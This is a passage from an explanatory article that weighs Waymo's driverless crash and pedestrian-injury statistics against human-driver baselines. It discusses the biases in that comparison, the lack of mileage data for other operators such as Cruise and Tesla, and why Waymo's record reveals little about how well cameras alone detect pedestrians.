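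The same test can be applied to pedestrian crashes. At the IIHS's overall human rate, corrected for unreported crashes, drivers would have hit about 34 pedestrians over 271.3 million miles, instead of the 93 that Waymo expects. The figure of 34 is probably too low, because Waymo does a much larger share of its driving in San Francisco than the human drivers in the IIHS data do. Even so, Waymo's seven crashes would be a reduction of 79% from that figure, with a confidence interval of about 57 to 92%.

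Neither source matches driving by time of day. Waymo says crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the available mileage data are annual averages. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving late at night than other traffic does, the comparison is biased against them.

The correction for unreported crashes is uncertain too, because it comes from national estimates and may not suit each city. Without it, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would fall from 93 to 63, and the reduction would fall from 93% to 89%.

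Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles causes a bigger error. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A driverless fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the human rate has to count vehicles too. Nationally, the human rate is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, compared with 1.9 crashes. Using the lower number overstates a driverless fleet's crash rate relative to human drivers by about 70%.

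Empty cars create a bias in the other direction. Nearly half of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS study's crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Across all operators, Jang found that someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. The driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had a passenger, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

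A pedestrian can be hurt whether or not the car has a passenger, so this bias barely affects the pedestrian figures. But empty trips expose pedestrians to extra traffic. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its pedestrian injury crashes per mile with a passenger would be double its rate per mile driven, and the reduction would be about 85% instead of 93%.

The human crash figures also include drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues say the average is still a useful baseline, but that beating it doesn't make a fleet "safe".

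Waymo's own staff carried out its research, but outsiders can check much of it because the company publishes its mileage and the report numbers of the crashes it counts. The IIHS reached a very similar figure for injury crashes, 81% fewer than human drivers. Its study isn't fully independent of Waymo's, because it used Waymo's mileage and two of its three authors had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies. Still, if there were no real reduction, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage threefold to produce the 68% figure.

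Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that ends without a collision. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, raised this objection, citing a traffic jam that Waymo cars caused on the Fourth of July. In a letter to the industry that month, NHTSA's administrator complained that driverless vehicles were entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because a fault could send them into closed freeway construction zones. Firefighters and roadworkers on foot are at risk in such places, even if the crash data don't yet show it.

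### Other companies

Nobody can calculate comparable rates for most other operators, because they must report crashes but not miles driven. The IIHS study found 50 possibly reportable crashes for Cruise, ten for Zoox and ten for all the rest. Ten crashes could be an excellent or an awful record, depending on whether the cars drove 50 million miles or 500,000. The IIHS wants NHTSA to require operators to report mileage. Waymo supports stricter reporting, but legislation in Congress has stalled, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

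*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used early San Francisco mileage from state regulators to compare Waymo's crash rate over about a million driverless miles with Cruise's over about 750,000. Cruise's rate was higher. Both distances are small, and the rates include minor incidents, but the result is a reason not to treat driverless cars as a single technology with a single safety record.

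Jang compares kinds of crash, which doesn't require the missing mileage. Like the method used for emergency braking, this one compares how often a car hit the vehicle ahead with how often it was hit from behind. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, whereas the two are equally common for human drivers. Without Waymo, the figure was 14, but with so few crashes it could be anywhere from 0 to 45. This suggests that other companies' cars also hit the vehicle ahead much less often than they are hit from behind, but it doesn't measure how often they crash or how well they avoid pedestrians.

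Tesla's cars had driven only about 380,000 miles with no one supervising by late July 2026, according to Electrek. At the rate Waymo uses as its human benchmark, an average driver would injure about 0.13 pedestrians over that distance, so even a record with no pedestrian injuries would be almost no evidence of safety. Because Tesla uses only cameras, its driverless record would be the best evidence on how safe a camera-based pedestrian detector is, but that record is among the shortest.

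### Why Waymo's record says little about its cameras

Waymo's crash data come from cars that combine cameras, lidar and radar, so they don't show how well the cameras alone detect pedestrians. Suppose one car's cameras miss one pedestrian in 100, and its other sensors miss one in 100 of those. A second car's cameras miss one in ten, and its other sensors miss one in 1,000 of those. Both cars miss one pedestrian in 10,000, but without lidar and radar the second would miss ten times as many as the first.

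How often a car hits someone depends on more than its sensors. A car that slows down near parked vehicles gives its detector more time, and a service that stays off fast roads avoids the places where a late detection is most likely to kill. Another company could use the same cameras and an equally accurate detector, yet have a much worse record because its cars drive faster or predict people's movements badly.

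The record also comes from particular software versions driven in particular places. The IIHS study covers driving up to 2024, mostly in Phoenix and San Francisco, and cautions that its results may not hold in new cities. Waymo has changed its software since then. A fleet's total mileage mixes old versions with new ones, so an update that made pedestrian detection worse could take months to show up in the crash rate, especially when the whole fleet has had only seven pedestrian injury crashes.

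Waymo's cars could still provide unusually good evidence about camera detectors. Whenever lidar detects a pedestrian, the company can check whether the cameras detected the same person, and how soon. That would give a miss rate for the cameras in real traffic, by day and night, without waiting for injuries. The rate would leave out people whom both lidar and the cameras missed. Waymo's public crash data don't include this rate.
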